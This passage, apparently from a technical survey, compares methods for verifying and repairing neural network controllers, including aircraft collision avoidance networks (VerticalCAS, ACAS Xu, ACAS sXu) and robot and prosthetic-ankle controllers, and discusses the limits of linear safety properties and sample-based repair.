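The requirements for these networks were far more complicated than the one for the cruise controller. They combined up to 112 separate conditions, and for one network the linear ones could be true or false together in as many as 39 trillion ways. Mosaic reduced these to about 19,000 queries. The results were:

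| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Total time | Time to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Climb | safe | none | 21 min | – |
| Do Not Descend | safe | none | 17 min | – |
| Descend 1,500 | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.5 h | 2 min |
| Climb 1,500 | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.2 h | 5 min |
| Strengthen Descent 1,500 | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.1 h | 58 min |
| Strengthen Climb 1,500 | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.9 h | 22 min |
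| Strengthen Descent 2,500 | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.7 h | 83 min |
| Strengthen Climb 2,500 | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.5 h | 32 min |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network had advised a climb of 1,500 feet per minute or more and then reversed to a strengthened descent, which led to a near miss six seconds later. For the six unsafe networks, Mosaic mapped all the violating regions, whereas Reluplex returned at most one point per slice.

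For the Do Not Climb network, linear bounds alone produced only spurious counterexamples, and the proof succeeded because Mosaic could discard them. An engineer with a purely linear method would have had to report the network as possibly unsafe. Teuber and colleagues conclude that the approach of Julian and colleagues is insufficient to prove safety. This case supports that conclusion, but Teuber and colleagues used the coarsest setting for the linear bounds, and a finer one might also have proved the network safe.

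The finding is compatible with the ten identical totals, because the network in that test had violations in 1,476 slices and moving the edges by a few feet did not remove them. Linearization is more likely to change the verdict on a network with no violations, because a single spurious counterexample can block the proof.

### Why the counts are not comparable

Julian and colleagues found 555 counterexamples for their Do Not Climb network and 449 for Do Not Descend. Most of these may be real, so the two studies do not show that exact analysis cleared networks the linearized check had wrongly rejected.

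One reason is that Teuber and colleagues left out Clear of Conflict, as Jeannin and colleagues had done in the theorem they relied on. This advisory permits any vertical speed, so following it indefinitely guarantees nothing, which makes it irrelevant to the theorem's definition of "safe". But 438 of the 555 counterexamples after Do Not Climb were Clear of Conflict advisories, as were 249 of the 449 after Do Not Descend. The "safe" verdicts therefore do not rule out these networks canceling a warning too early, the most common failure in the earlier study.

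That leaves 117 and 200 counterexamples with other advisories. Teuber and colleagues found no violations even though they used the stricter condition, "safe" instead of "safeable", probably because they searched fewer states. The theorem assumes that the advisory already in force is safe and concerns whether the next one is safe too. Julian and colleagues searched every state in which any advisory was safeable, including many where the previous one had stopped being safe.

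Safety also depends on the assumption that the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, a partial search found near misses for both networks that had been safe against level flight. For instance, after a Do Not Climb advisory, one network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and caused a near miss.

In a third study, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved a whole set of VerticalCAS networks safe, including the Clear of Conflict advisory. They trained nine smaller networks for level-flying intruders and followed all possible encounters second by second. Over a fixed one-second step, the new altitude depends linearly on speed and acceleration, so they had no curve to linearize. Their approximation came from dividing the states into 653,600 boxes and assuming that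 any advisory the network might give somewhere in a box could occur anywhere in it.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved that no near miss can happen if the pilot's acceleration stays within 5 feet per second squared of its expected value. After a Clear of Conflict advisory, this means that the pilot accelerates by at most 8 feet per second squared in either direction. With a tolerance of 6 instead of 5, the method could no longer exclude a near miss, though the boxes may be the reason. A three-second delay in the pilot's response was a bigger problem, because the network could keep reversing its advice. They restored the guarantee by blocking a second reversal.

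| | Julian and colleagues | Teuber and colleagues | Julian and Kochenderfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Advisory is safeable whenever one exists | Next advisory is safe if the pilot keeps following it | No near miss in any state the aircraft can reach |
| Clear of Conflict | Included | Left out | Included, with limited acceleration |
| ReLUs per network | 270 | 270 | 125 |
| What they counted | Slices with a counterexample | Regions where the network is linear and breaks the formula | Nothing, since the result is "safe" or "not proved" |

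The 3,957 slices and the roughly 114,000 regions in the exact analysis are counts of different things, so their ratio is not an error rate for linearization. A slice can contain many linear regions of the network, and one linear region can extend across several slices.

### Matching the table instead

Christensen and colleagues avoid the geometry by requiring the system to match the original table at every grid point. They run the network on every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a small correction table, which the system checks first. In their best designs, the network reproduces at least 97% of the entries and the correction table supplies the rest. Because the number of entries is finite, this check needs no linear approximation and leaves no counterexamples at the grid points.

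The guarantee does not cover the space between grid points, where a real aircraft will almost always be. Even at the grid points, the system is only as safe as the table. Jeannin and colleagues found millions of safeable violations in the ACAS X prototype's tables, and a network that copied those tables perfectly would have reproduced them all.

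## ACAS Xu: advisory properties compared with collisions

The requirements for VerticalCAS had curved edges because researchers derived them from the paths on which aircraft collide. The best-known requirements in neural network verification are the ones Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large unmanned aircraft. These have no curved edges, and a solver can check them exactly as written. But none of them rules out a collision, and a later search for collisions found some within a minute.

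### The 45 networks

ACAS Xu tells an aircraft to turn, not to climb or descend. Its score table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and the research networks that approximate an early version need about 3 megabytes, according to Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
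- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second

Angles are in radians and positive to the left. The five outputs are scores for Clear of Conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas VerticalCAS issues the one with the highest.

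The system selects a network using two more quantities, the previous advisory (five possible values) and τ (nine). The quantity τ is the time until the aircraft lose *vertical* separation. At τ = 0 they are at about the same altitude, so only turning can keep them apart.

### Ten linear properties

| | Situation and required advice | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: Clear of Conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, no answer on 4 |
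| 2 | Same situation: Clear of Conflict is not the worst option | 36 | fails on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not Clear of Conflict | 42 | holds |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: not Clear of Conflict | 42 | holds |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | holds |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: Clear of Conflict | 1 | holds |
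| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or Clear of Conflict | 1 | fails |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away: Clear of Conflict | 1 | holds |

Property 3 applies to inputs with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

The network violates the property when the clear-of-conflict score, y_COC, is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. A violation must satisfy all four of these linear inequalities, so the solver has one polytope to search.

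Property 8 has an "or" in its conclusion. It applies when

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −0.75 × 3.141592, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1,

and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200. Either weak left or Clear of Conflict must then have the lowest score. The network breaks this property if one of the other three advisories scores below both of them. For strong left, the condition is y_SL < y_WL and y_SL < y_COC. The solver checks this pair of inequalities and the corresponding pairs for weak right and strong right.

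None of this involves approximation, so any loss comes from the choice of property. On a map, the positions in property 3 form a curved strip, but distance and angle are inputs of the network, so the solver can handle the strip as an ordinary box.

### What a proof or a violation is worth

If the aircraft in property 3 are at the same altitude, they start at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they come within 500 feet of each other in about 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by roughly 13 feet. A near miss therefore occurs regardless of what the network advises, and proving property 3 for the τ = 0 networks does not show whether they prevent one. Property 5 applies to a τ = 0 network when the aircraft are 250 to 400 feet apart, after the near miss has already begun.

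The input regions that the properties cover are also small. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of a network's input range by volume. Julian and Kochenderfer call the properties "only sanity checks", which seems fair.

A violation can be equally uninformative. Property 2 concerns an intruder at least 55,948 feet away, with v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60. Clear of Conflict ought to score well in this situation, but on 35 of the 36 networks Katz and colleagues found an input for which it had the worst score. They report that this was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The aircraft also need at least 44 seconds to come within 500 feet, which leaves time for dozens of new advisories. These violations are false alarms as evidence about collisions, even though the solver was correct and nothing had been linearized.

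*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much of the region violates property 2. An exact count splits the region until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but on these networks it did not finish within 24 hours. A faster method cuts the region so that about half of a sample of violations lies on each side, keeps one side at random and repeats. When the remaining piece is small enough, the method counts the violations there and doubles the result once for every cut. It then reduces each of 350 such estimates slightly and takes the smallest, which gives a lower bound that is correct with at least 99% probability. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

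The network with the highest range acts after a weak left advisory, and its violating share was between 2.35% and 5.22%. The upper bounds for the other eight weak left networks, and for six that act after weak right, were no higher than 5.22%. The inputs were drawn evenly from the region of property 2, so these shares do not measure how often the violating advice would occur in flight.

An interval that starts at zero may mean there are no violations. One network had an interval of 0% to 2.54%, but a separate check with α,β-CROWN proved that it meets the property. That check proved the property for two networks, so Marzari and colleagues count 34 failures instead of 35.

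Property 8 was more useful because its counterexample showed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also indicated this disagreement, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining the network.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions. They assumed favorable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, also at a constant speed. When the advisory is Clear of Conflict, the aircraft flies straight. Pilot or sensor error therefore could not explain a collision.

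An unsafe state is one where τ = 0 and the distance is below 500 feet. Bak and Tran start from these states and work back:

1. They divide the unsafe states into cells by position, speed and heading. The coarsest grid uses steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Together with the previous advisory and whether the altitudes differ beforehand, this gives 1,267,200 cases.
2. For each case, they compute every state from which the last advisory leads there in one second.
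3. They run the networks on those earlier states to see where the system would really have given that advisory, and discard the rest.
4. They repeat the second and third steps. If no states remain, the case is safe. If the search reaches a distance above 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, there is a complete path from a normal start to a near miss.

In step 3, Bak and Tran's search rounds each state to its cell before running the network. All states in a cell then get the same advice, so one run per cell is enough, however large the network is, and they never have to analyse its ReLUs. However, a proof then covers only the rounded system, which can give different advice from the original.

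**The linear approximation is tiny by comparison.** At a constant turn rate, the positions and velocity components one second ago are linear functions of the present ones, so step 2 maps one polytope exactly to another. The starting set must be approximated, because a range of speeds and headings forms a curved piece of a ring in velocity components. Bak and Tran enclose this piece in a five-cornered polygon, made from its own four corners and the point beyond the outer arc where the tangents at the arc's two ends meet. This outer approximation is the safe choice because the search must not miss an unsafe state. For headings 1.5 degrees apart and a top speed of 1,200 feet per second, the fifth corner corresponds to a speed of 1,200.1 feet per second. Over a minute, the excess adds up to about 6 feet, while the position cells are 500 feet wide.

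If the search finds a path, Bak and Tran simulate the encounter from a starting point on that path, using the original networks without rounding. If this produces no near miss, they make the cells smaller and search again. They prove that the process eventually ends with either a proof for the rounded system or a near miss in the original one.

### The collisions

The coarsest grid was enough. Usually within a minute, the search found paths that also ended in near misses with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four encounters, two of them from later, narrower searches:

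| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 ft | The system turned the aircraft as soon as the intruder came into range |
| 114 | 1,100 | 254 ft | The system turned the aircraft into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 ft | The intruder came from another altitude, and the system kept advising right turns |
| 111 | 390 | under 500 ft | The advice switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the near miss |

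The second case is the most troubling because, based on the published starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. The first is less clear-cut because on straight courses they would have passed about 490 feet apart, which is also just within the limit.

In the fourth case, the advice changed as the intruder crossed the line directly behind the aircraft, where θ jumps from −π to π. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the change.

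The third case is the weakest evidence because it is only 1.5 feet inside the limit and may depend on a discrepancy in the set-up. Katz and colleagues list 40 seconds as one of the nine values of τ, where Bak and Tran list 50. With a value of 40, the system would have used a different network for ten of the 75 seconds. The other three encounters are unaffected because τ is zero throughout.

In the first three encounters, none of the ten properties applies at any second, because the speeds, angles or previous advisories are always outside the regions that Katz and colleagues chose. These three near misses would still happen even if all ten properties held on every network they concern.

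Such collisions are rare in randomly chosen encounters. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations at equal altitude, with starting states spread evenly over the operating range, and found about 11 near misses per million. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the rate was about one in 21 million. The simulations also missed the more surprising cases. At equal altitude, the fastest own aircraft in a simulated near miss flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a near miss at 882 feet per second.

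Most of the near misses involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with v_own limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With cells half as wide in position and speed, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed up to 1,200. They found the third encounter in the table at a v_own of 964, just below that range. Limiting the intruder to low speeds did not help, as the fourth encounter shows.

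This proof has another gap because Bak and Tran check for near misses only once per second. At a relative speed of 2,000 feet per second, an intruder crosses the whole 1,000-foot zone in half a second and could do so between two checks. Enlarging the sets slightly would close this gap. The difference between the rounded and original systems disappears if engineers build the rounding into the aircraft, which usually reduces performance slightly.

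### Networks that fail a local check but avoid collisions

A related system shows the opposite pattern. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks on an early table for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They first tested *local robustness*, meaning here that the advice stays the same throughout a region where the table gives the same advice at every grid point. They grouped neighbouring grid points into boxes, sampled about 1% of the boxes for 45 of the networks, and measured how much of each sampled box got the expected advice.

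The median network was robust in 99.66% of the tested volume and the worst in 67.03%. Every network gave unexpected advice somewhere.

These networks take the intruder's position as x and y instead of distance and angle, so the boxes from the table become curved strips. Irfan and colleagues fit straight edges inside each strip, using a chord for the outer arc and a tangent for the inner one. By the direction rule, every counterexample is real, but the solver never examines the slivers between the edges and the arcs. At the maximum range of 36,656 feet, the chord cuts off up to 113 feet of a strip 9 degrees wide and up to 2,790 feet of one 45 degrees wide. The measured percentages therefore leave out some of the region, as well as the areas where the advice is supposed to change.

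Irfan and colleagues then checked whether the aircraft can collide, dividing the states into cells and using the method that Julian and Kochenderfer had applied to VerticalCAS. With 6.9 million cells, the result was inconclusive. With 34.6 million, they proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart when they reach the same altitude. The same analysis of the original table guaranteed only 781 feet.

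The unexpected advice was therefore harmless in the encounters that this proof covers. But the proof fixes the speeds at 186 and 142 feet per second, while the robustness test covered all speeds, so some of the failures may matter at other speeds. The proof also assumes exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight. If both turn rates may vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed distance falls to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second it falls to 475 feet, which is no longer enough. The guarantee is much stronger for encounters that begin at equal altitude, where the guaranteed distance is 820 feet even at 0.5 degrees per second.

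### How far closed-loop proofs reach

Julian and Kochenderfer had obtained similar results for HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with smaller networks and fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. They proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, using 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. They continued the calculation until the set of possible states stopped changing, 115 seconds after the aircraft reached the same altitude, so the guarantee has no time limit.

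This proof failed when the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly. Networks trained to warn earlier could tolerate a variation of 0.2 degrees per second, but they issued alerts more often. The method could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because an equally fast and agile intruder can chase the other aircraft. It also failed when the measured position could be off by 5% of the distance. In many cells the networks might then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis has to allow for endless reversals.

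Clavière and colleagues studied the original ACAS Xu networks and, unlike Bak and Tran, covered the time between advisories. They considered only an intruder that appears 8,000 feet away at the same altitude, with the two aircraft flying at 700 and 600 feet per second. In 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states, but for only about 75% of those in which the intruder approached from the front left or right. The remaining states are undecided because the method encloses the possible motion in boxes that may be too large.

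| Study | Own speed / intruder speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 200 / 185 | safe |
| Irfan and colleagues, ACAS sXu | 186 / 142 | safe |
| Clavière and colleagues, ACAS Xu | 700 / 600 | safe for 90.3% of starting states |
| Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu with rounding | 200 / 185 | safe at whole seconds |
| Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu with rounding | 1,000–1,200 / 0–1,200 | safe at whole seconds |
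| Bak and Tran, original ACAS Xu | 100–1,200 / 0–1,200 | near misses |

These proofs are consistent with the near misses in the last row, because the first two concern other networks and the ACAS Xu proofs cover different speeds or a modified system.

### The case for simple properties

The ten properties can be checked without a model of how aircraft move. If property 3 holds, it holds even when the pilot responds slowly or the intruder turns, whereas a change of 0.2 degrees per second in turn rate can invalidate a closed-loop proof. A violation also identifies one network and one input, which makes retraining easier, as with property 8.

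The properties are also fairly quick to check. In 2017, a proof of property 3 took an average of 11 minutes per network. Because the networks and properties have stayed the same, researchers can use them to measure solvers' progress. Katz and colleagues needed about 39 minutes on average to find a violation of property 2, and Marzari and colleagues report about 8 seconds with α,β-CROWN, though part of the gain may come from newer hardware. In 2026, ACAS Xu is still used mainly as a standard benchmark for solvers, alongside newer benchmarks such as cersyve. Researchers also use the networks to test repair methods.

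The argument based on computing time has become weaker. Bak and Tran found real near misses in less time than an average proof of property 3 had taken. Their proofs for the rounded system took 32 minutes for the range of high speeds and about one minute at the fixed speeds of HorizontalCAS. These short run times depend on a small number of inputs, so they would not carry over to a network that reads camera images.

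Better properties could close the gap for systems with well-understood physics. Clavière and colleagues argue that one cannot break a system's safety requirement down into a complete specification for its network, because the intended behaviour usually exists only as a set of examples. But Teuber and colleagues derived a condition on every output of the cruise controller from the requirement that it never crash. That condition was curved, as were the ones for VerticalCAS. The ACAS Xu properties are exactly linear because Katz and colleagues wrote them as plausible advice for particular situations, without deriving them from collisions. They suggested combining their solver with an analysis of safe regions to verify that the advice prevents collisions, and an engineer who does so will have to handle curved conditions again.

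## Repairing a network to meet a linear constraint

Verification leaves a network unchanged, so an error in the linearized requirement matters only if the network produces outputs on which the original and linearized requirements disagree. Repair can create such outputs. A repair program changes the weights until the linearized requirement holds and usually stops there, because further changes tend to reduce accuracy. Some repaired outputs therefore end up on the edge of the permitted region, where a small error in the edge's position determines whether they are safe.

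### The cheapest repair can stop at a corner

Suppose a network sets a robot's velocity, and the speed must not exceed 1 metre per second. The permitted velocities form a disk. An engineer replaces the disk with the square around it, so each velocity component must lie between −1 and 1. For some input, the network outputs (1.4, 1.3), a speed of 1.91. A repair program that minimizes the squared change in this output will move it to the nearest point of the square, the corner (1, 1). The speed there is 1.41, 41% above the limit, but the linearized requirement holds and the program reports success. The nearest point of the disk is (0.73, 0.68).

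The repair moves every output with both components above 1 to this same corner, which is as far outside the disk as any point in the square. If the square is inside the disk, the repair moves these outputs to (0.71, 0.71), where the speed is exactly 1. However, the inner square also changes a safe velocity of (0.9, 0) to (0.71, 0), which slows the robot by 21% unnecessarily.

A real network uses the same weights for many inputs, so a repair can't move each output separately, and some outputs will land well inside the allowed region. But if meeting the requirement made any loss of accuracy necessary, at least one output will normally lie on the region's edge.

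### Changing one layer

Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, treat repair as an optimization problem over a finite list of sampled inputs. For sample n, let tₙ be the target output from training and yₙ the output after the repair. The program minimizes

Σ ‖yₙ − tₙ‖² + δ

where δ limits how much any weight or constant in the chosen layer may change. The first term is there because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on inputs that worked before. The constraints ensure that yₙ is what the changed network really computes, and that it meets the requirement at every sample from the region under repair. The requirement has to be linear in the output.

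The program changes only one layer to keep the arithmetic linear. At each sample, the values entering that layer are known numbers, so multiplying them by unknown weights gives a linear expression. If two layers changed, unknown weights would multiply each other. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that such products turn problems about networks from linear arithmetic into systems of polynomial inequalities.

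Each ReLU after the changed weights still needs a yes/no variable for every sample, to record whether it is active. This makes the problem a *mixed-integer quadratic program*, which has a squared objective, linear constraints and some yes/no variables. With 150 samples and one layer of 32 ReLUs, that makes 4,800 yes/no variables. Changing only the last layer requires none, since no ReLU follows it, but a repair may then be impossible.

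Apart from rounding errors, a solution guarantees the requirement at the sampled inputs, but not at the inputs between them. Wurm warns that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round the result, which changes the problem they were solving. Outputs exactly on the constraint's boundary are the first to fail after rounding, so a small margin is worth adding even though it makes the constraint stricter.

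### A robot, an arm and an artificial ankle

One of the experiments in the 2021 paper involves a real curved requirement. A simulated robot drives to a goal and must stay out of a disk of radius 0.2 centred at (−1.5, −3). The network receives the robot's position (x, y) and heading θ, and it chooses a forward speed v and a turning speed. Majd and colleagues use a *control barrier function*, a quantity that is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside it:

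h = (x + 1.5)² + (y + 3)² − 0.2²

The robot stays out of the disk if h never falls too quickly for its current value. This gives the condition

2v[(x + 1.5) cos θ + (y + 3) sin θ] + γh ≥ 0

where γ sets how fast the robot may approach. The formula is curved in x, y and θ, but these are known numbers at each sample, so the condition is linear in v. A robot heading straight for the centre from a distance of 1 may drive at up to 0.48γ. At a distance of 0.4 the limit is 0.15γ, and at the edge it is zero.

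This method does not replace the disk with a polygon, so it avoids the corner problem. The condition is stricter than the intended requirement, because it also forbids fast approaches where the robot would have turned away in time. The condition does not include the turning speed, so it can make the robot slow down but not steer around the obstacle. A second condition, derived in the same way from the squared distance to the goal, keeps the robot moving towards the goal, but the first takes priority when the two conflict.

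Majd and colleagues repaired the network's last layer using 100 reference trajectories. In the plotted paths, the repaired controller avoids the obstacle and the robot slows down near it. Majd and colleagues do not count violations before and after the repair or measure how much longer the trips take. The guarantee covers only the sampled states, but the barrier argument is valid only if the condition holds at every state the robot passes through.

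In another experiment, the constraint is already linear but applies to the wrong quantity. A network predicts the position of a robot arm's hand from its joint angles, and the repair makes it predict x ≤ 0.5 for all inputs, because a person may be working beyond that line. The repair changes the prediction but not how the arm moves. If the joint angles put the hand at x = 0.7, the repaired network will still predict x ≤ 0.5.

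Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, applied the method to an artificial lower leg. The network sets the ankle angle using the last ten readings of the angles and angular velocities of the upper and lower leg. They recorded one healthy person's walk to train it, repaired it with 150 samples and tested it on 2,000 others. The three constraints in the simulations were all linear by nature:

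- **Angle.** The ankle angle must not exceed 10 degrees.
- **Rate.** The angle must not change by more than a fixed amount from one step to the next. This is linear because the network also receives its own previous outputs.
- **Forbidden box.** If the thigh angle is between −2 and −0.5 degrees, the ankle angle must be at most 1 or at least 3. The "or" needs another yes/no variable but no approximation.

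The table compares layer repair with training a new network on corrected data, averaged over 50 runs.

| Constraint | Violations fixed: repair / retraining | Safe outputs made unsafe: repair / retraining | Average change in output: repair / retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 99% / 98% | 0.09% / 0.65% | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Rate | 98% / 98% | 0.19% / 0.28% | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Forbidden box | 93% / 76% | 0.11% / 0.12% | 0.35 / 0.31 |

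For the two simpler constraints, retraining worked about as well as repair. Repair had a much clearer advantage for the constraint with an "or", although 7% of the violations in the test set remained. Changing the last layer could not satisfy the rate or box constraint even at the samples, so Majd and colleagues changed the layer before it. The average change in output is only a rough measure of lost performance, because the constraint requires some of that change.

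The repaired controllers then ran on a real device for ten minutes of walking. The same healthy person wore it on a frame around the lower leg, which made the steps slower and less symmetrical than those in the training data. The ankle angle stayed within this test's limits of −14 to 24 degrees, and the rate constraint also held.

The unit of the rate limit is unclear. Majd and colleagues define it as the difference between two successive angles but give it as 2 degrees *per second*. If the steps are 10 milliseconds apart, like the sensor readings, a difference of 2 degrees is 200 degrees per second. A true limit of 2 degrees per second would barely let the ankle move, so they presumably mean 2 degrees per step. Both versions are linear, but they differ by a factor of 100, so anyone who reuses the constraint must first determine which one is meant.

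The box is also an illustration. The intended requirement is to avoid positions that damage a patient's joints, and only a clinician could say how well a rectangle describes those positions.

### Closing the gap between samples

Alternating repair and verification can cover the inputs between the samples. The verifier looks for remaining violations, the repair program adds them to its samples, and the process repeats. If it stops, the requirement holds throughout the region the verifier checked, but it is not guaranteed to stop. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, tried this with the limit on the ankle angle. They drew a box around each input that had caused a violation and measured the share of boxes in which every input was safe. For boxes of radius 0.5, the share was 100% after one round. For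 boxes of radius 1, it was 88% after the second round and 100% after the third.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, cover whole polytopes without such a loop. Within one linear piece of a network, a linear condition that holds at the corners holds everywhere, so repairing the corners is enough. But changing a weight usually moves the pieces too, so Sotoudeh and Thakur keep two copies of the network. One determines which ReLUs are active, and the other computes the output using that activation pattern. Changing one layer of the second copy leaves the pieces where they are, and the output depends linearly on the changes. A linear program can then find the smallest repair or prove that none exists for that layer.

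The two copies of the network can differ after a repair, so the output may jump at the edge of a piece. Majd and colleagues consider this unacceptable for a robot controller. This does not happen if the repair changes only the last layer, because both copies are then identical up to that layer.

### The "or" in property 8

Property 8 of ACAS Xu, which requires weak left or Clear of Conflict, caused two difficulties for Sotoudeh and Thakur. The network has five inputs, but they could compute its linear pieces only in one or two dimensions, so they repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations. And a linear program cannot express an "or". At each corner of a linear piece, they therefore required whichever of the two permitted advisories the faulty network already scored higher. (ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the *lowest* score, so "higher" presumably means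 "preferred".)

This errs on the safe side at a single point, but between corners it is safe only if all corners of a piece have the same required advisory. Suppose the scores for weak left, Clear of Conflict and strong left are 0, 10 and 1 at one corner, and 10, 0 and 1 at another. Both corners satisfy property 8. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 1, so the network advises strong left, which has the lowest score, and violates the property. Sotoudeh and Thakur state that their repaired network satisfies property 8 everywhere on the ten slices, but they describe choosing the advisory corner by corner and do not mention this case. Choosing one advisory for each piece would rule it out.

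The repair took 21 seconds and worked only in the last layer. For the other layers, the program proved that no repair could meet the stricter condition, which leaves open whether one could have met property 8 itself. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested the repaired network on 5,466 violations from outside the ten slices. The repair corrected 5,176 of them (94.7%) and broke none of 5,466 points that had been right before. Ordinary fine-tuning left fewer violations, 216 compared with 290, but broke 650 of the correct points. Because 290 violations remain, the repaired network still fails property 8 as a whole.

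Majd and colleagues repaired the same network in 2021 with a different replacement for the "or". As written, their condition requires both weak left and Clear of Conflict to score below the other three advisories. This is stricter than necessary because it rejects an output in which weak left is best and Clear of Conflict is worst. But the condition is a set of linear inequalities, so if it holds at the corners of a linear piece, it also holds between them. However, they applied it only at individual points, to correct two groups of violations that a verifier had found. The repair changed the last layer's weights by at most about 0.001, but it does not prove the property for the rest of the region.

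Other methods try to repair whole input regions. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) describes a verifier-guided method that adjusts the neurons most responsible for a violation. It succeeded in 98.46% of its ACAS Xu tasks, taking 6.5 minutes on average, and each successful repair is guaranteed to satisfy the property. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents REASSURE, which adds a patch to each faulty linear piece. Its aircraft test used a three-input HorizontalCAS network so that Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool could run for comparison. On the artificial ankle, REASSURE did well with the angle limit, but with the rate limit it fixed only 19% of the violations and made 85% of the safe test outputs unsafe.

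### Avoiding regions with dents and holes

In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik (2025) train networks to avoid non-convex unsafe regions. A *hybrid zonotope* uses continuous and yes/no variables to describe a union of polytopes. If a ReLU network's inputs form a hybrid zonotope, so do its outputs, and the description grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

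The method computes the factor by which the input set must be scaled for the outputs to just touch the unsafe region. Training increases this factor, and once it exceeds 1, the full input set is safe. An exact check runs every five training steps, and training ends as soon as it succeeds. The guarantee covers every input in the set, but the outputs may still lie close to the edge of the unsafe region, so that edge has to be in the right place.

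The largest networks had 240 neurons and took about 48 seconds. For a network of 20 neurons, an earlier method from the same group needed 27 minutes, while the new one took a tenth of a second. Chung and Kousik report that, in a control problem with a network of only three hidden neurons, the results were very sensitive to the training settings.

Chung and Kousik's most realistic example is a car that drifts sideways into a parking space. Their method is exact only for flat-sided sets, so they had to approximate everything else. They replaced the car's circular outline with a polygon that encloses it, which errs on the side of safety. They also replaced the car's unknown equations of motion with a small network and enlarged the obstacles by the network's largest error in a sample. The car avoided the obstacles after 80 training steps, but the guarantee fails if the network's error anywhere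 exceeds the largest error in the sample.

### Repairing the proof instead of the controller

When a controller was safe until a new obstacle appeared, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, first try to repair the safety proof. The proof is a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the system's state. B must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and its value at the next step must be at most λ times its present value, where λ is between 0 and 1. If B meets these conditions, the system never reaches an unsafe state from any starting state.

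B is a neural network, and the program changes only its last layer, in a region around the obstacle. At any state, the controller's action and the next state are known, so all three conditions are linear in the unknown weights, even if the system's dynamics are nonlinear. The program checks the conditions on a grid of states and, to cover the states in between, requires each condition to hold with a margin based on the grid spacing and on how quickly the functions involved can change. This provides the guarantee that repair at samples lacks, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

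If no certificate exists for the current controller, the program adjusts the controller too, and as a last resort it retrains both near the obstacle. Lv and colleagues added five obstacles to each of four simulated systems and restored the guarantee every time. For most obstacles after the first, changing the certificate alone was enough, which took 11 to 85 seconds on average, depending on the system. The first obstacle in the pendulum task needed retraining and took 15 minutes. After all five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than with the original controller, which had no guarantee for the new obstacles.

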